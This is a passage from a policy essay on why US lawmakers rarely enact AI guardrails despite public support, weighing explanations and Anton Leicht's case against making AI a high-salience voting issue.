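Policy is hard to change even with broad public support. "Testing Theories of American Politics" found that when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. On that record, Congress was more likely than not to disappoint the 81% who want guardrails on AI, whatever the companies did. It is also too early to judge the outcome. The paper counts changes made within four years of a survey, and the AI Policy Institute's poll finding 77% support for more regulation dates from January 2024, so that period ends in January 2028.

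### Explanations that rely less on industry influence

Politicians may be responding correctly to weakly held opinions. If most people who want guardrails on AI don't care much about the subject, a legislator who focuses on prices instead is representing them well. The local votes support this explanation, since officials gave way where residents cared enough to collect signatures. Children's safety is harder to explain this way, because parents presumably care a lot about chatbots that could harm their children, yet Newsom vetoed the stricter of California's two chatbot bills. Neither party has clearly won voters' trust on AI, which also gives both less to gain from acting.

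Lawmakers may also not know what to require, even with many proposals to choose from. The American Action Forum classifies about half of the 99 bills on its list as aimed at reducing AI's harms. Congress had little trouble passing the Take It Down Act, where the harm and the remedy were both clear. It has had much more trouble regulating advanced models, because experts disagree about which tests would identify a dangerous one. But companies that want no rules have a reason to exaggerate this uncertainty, and California and New York have both passed requirements, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

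Competition with China gives politicians another reason to hold back on regulating AI. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group formed in November 2025, promised to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China". Most voters in Change Research's poll still preferred stricter rules, so this argument may be more persuasive in Washington than outside it. But competition with China doesn't explain why Congress also failed to act on households paying for data centers' power lines. It is also hard to reconcile with the decision to drop limits on selling advanced chips to China, although defenders of the sales argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology.

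Slow lawmaking explains much of the gap at the federal level, since any 41 senators can block most bills. A draft bill from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to reach a compromise. It offered companies a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development and offered safety advocates twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The same obstacles also protected the public's preference by making a ban on state laws hard to pass. They can't explain the vetoes in California, where the legislature had already passed the bills.

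A combination of theories explains the evidence better than any single one. Congress rarely acts, so both sides find it easier to block national rules than to pass them. Companies succeed most often when a single executive makes the decision or few people are paying attention, while the public's best chance comes when a few people have a lot at stake.

### The dispute over raising salience

If companies do well when few people are watching, advocates of AI rules would seem to gain by drawing attention to the subject. Schneier on Security made that case in March 2026, urging movement leaders and state officials to mobilize people on issues beyond data centers and make AI a voting issue. In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that this strategy is usually a mistake.

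Leicht expects AI policy to become volatile once voters care about it. If people come to see AI as a major cause of job losses, they will blame it even when unemployment rises for other reasons. Politicians will also fit AI into their existing causes. Senator Bernie Sanders can treat it as another case of corporate power, and Senator Josh Hawley as another reason to fight the big technology companies. Support for a rule will then depend on the economy and on how popular those causes are, and little on whether the rule would work.

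Leicht accepts that public pressure is effective at blocking policies. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear an AI catastrophe could oppose the ban on state AI laws without agreeing on anything else. When Congress turned to which rules to adopt, these allies had little agreement on what to ask for. Leicht also thinks some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work to AI, can't pass without public pressure.

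Leicht treats safety rules for the most advanced models differently because a badly designed rule could do more harm than good. Heavy-handed limits on releasing models might lead companies to use their best systems only inside their own labs, where the public has less control over them. His example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which safety advocates had encouraged. He considers it so poorly designed that even its sympathizers defend it only as a way to send a message. He wants safety rules negotiated away from public attention, with both sides using their political money to keep the subject out of campaigns for a while.

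Advocates reply that companies don't want rules and will spend heavily to prevent them, so only public anger gives them a reason to compromise. Leicht reports this objection himself and calls it rational. His answer is partly a warning to the companies that if they refuse every compromise, moderate advocates will turn to populists and the eventual rules will be worse for everyone. But that warning only works if some advocates are ready to make AI a more prominent public issue. If they all followed his advice not to, companies would have less to fear from refusing.

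California's experience offers some support for both sides. SB 1047 caused a loud public fight, and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts to study the issue, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53. The fight probably helped put safety rules on the agenda, and the quieter work that followed produced a law. On data centers, by contrast, public anger led the House to pass an electricity bill that states could ignore, which is close to the imprecision Leicht warns about.

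Leicht concedes that his plan would "delay a certain amount of public say on the issue" and writes that this worries him too. He argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their terms, and that voters can then judge what they did. He would give them until at least the next presidential election, in 2028.

But voters can only judge decisions they hear about, and quiet negotiation favors corporations and their trade groups, which account for 82% of the lobbying relationships on AI. Leicht replies that this isn't a fight between "scrappy NGOs" and big tobacco, because advocates of regulation have money and good connections in Washington. The election spending supports him, but the lobbying figures don't. The timing is also a problem for anyone worried about losing control of advanced AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin,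 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI systems could become able to develop their own successors in 2027. If Clark is right, voters who wait until 2028 would be judging rules for a technology that had already reached that point.
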